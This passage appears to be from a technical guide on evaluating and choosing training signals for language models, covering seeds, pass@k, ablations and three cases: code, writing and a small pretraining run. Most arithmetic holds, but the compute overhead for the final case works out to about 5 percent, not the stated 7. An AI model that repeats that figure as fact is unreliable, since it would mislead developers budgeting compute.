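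Each version needs several seeds, and the results should include the runs that failed. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two methods' mean scores, with three runs each, has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 1-point gain would be weak evidence of a real improvement.

The main measurements are:

- Cross-entropy on held-out text, both from the training domain and from elsewhere.
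- Accuracy with one attempt and with many. If $c$ of $m$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate of pass@k is $1-\binom{m-c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$. With 2 correct answers out of 128, pass@64 is about 75 percent.
- Tasks outside the training domain, such as general knowledge after training on mathematics. Bansal and colleagues would have missed the damage from fine-tuning if they had tested only mathematics.
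- Results after every later stage. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) criticizes earlier work on instruction data in pretraining for not checking whether its gains lasted through reasoning-heavy fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

To find out what each signal contributes, a developer should remove one at a time from the full recipe. Adding it to a plain model can give a different answer, as in this made-up example:

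| Extra prediction head | Checker rewards | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% |
| Yes | No | 53% |
| No | Yes | 64% |
| Yes | Yes | 65% |

Adding the head to the plain model gains 3 points, but removing it from the full recipe loses only 1. The 1-point loss is the relevant figure for a developer who plans to use checker rewards anyway. With three signals, testing every combination takes eight training runs per seed, while testing the full recipe and then removing each signal in turn takes four.

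### Three cases

**A code model with tests.** A developer with a pretrained model and a large set of programming problems should start with fine-tuning and then use the tests as rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the developer can sample perhaps 64 attempts at each problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves on some of many, and repeating the selection as the model improves. If almost nothing passes, more mid-training on relevant code is better than more rollouts. The developer could also give partial credit for passing some tests, as long as the final reward requires passing all of them. The developer should use hidden tests to judge whether the model has improved. An extra prediction head is worth adding if the developer is also pretraining the model or needs faster generation.

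For a writing assistant, the training signal has to come from examples and people's choices, because no program can decide whether a letter is tactful. The developer should first fine-tune the model on good writing, then collect comparisons between its own drafts and train on them with DPO. For a model with $N$ parameters, training on a pair of 500-token drafts takes about $2 \times 500 \times 8N = 8{,}000N$ floating-point operations, including the reference copy. Using GRPO with a KL penalty on eight new drafts of that length requires $40{,}000N$, excluding any judging. A reward model or judge becomes worthwhile when the developer needs scores for many new drafts. Factual accuracy still needs a separate test. Step scores help little because good writing has no agreed sequence of steps.

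**A small pretraining run.** Suppose a developer wants to train a 300-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. The ordinary next-token loss is the best default, because extra prediction heads have often failed to help models of this size. The developer should probably try better data first. A bag-of-words head could be the second experiment, since it needs no other model, but it has to beat a baseline trained with equal compute. Rewards make sense only if the model has a narrow task with a checker. A run of 1,000 updates, each with 128 problems and eight 500-token responses per problem, would generate 512 million tokens. At $8N$ FLOPs per token, it would add about 7 percent to the pretraining compute. The developer should first check that the pretrained model sometimes solves the problems, and should keep the pretrained checkpoint in case the rewards weaken other abilities.
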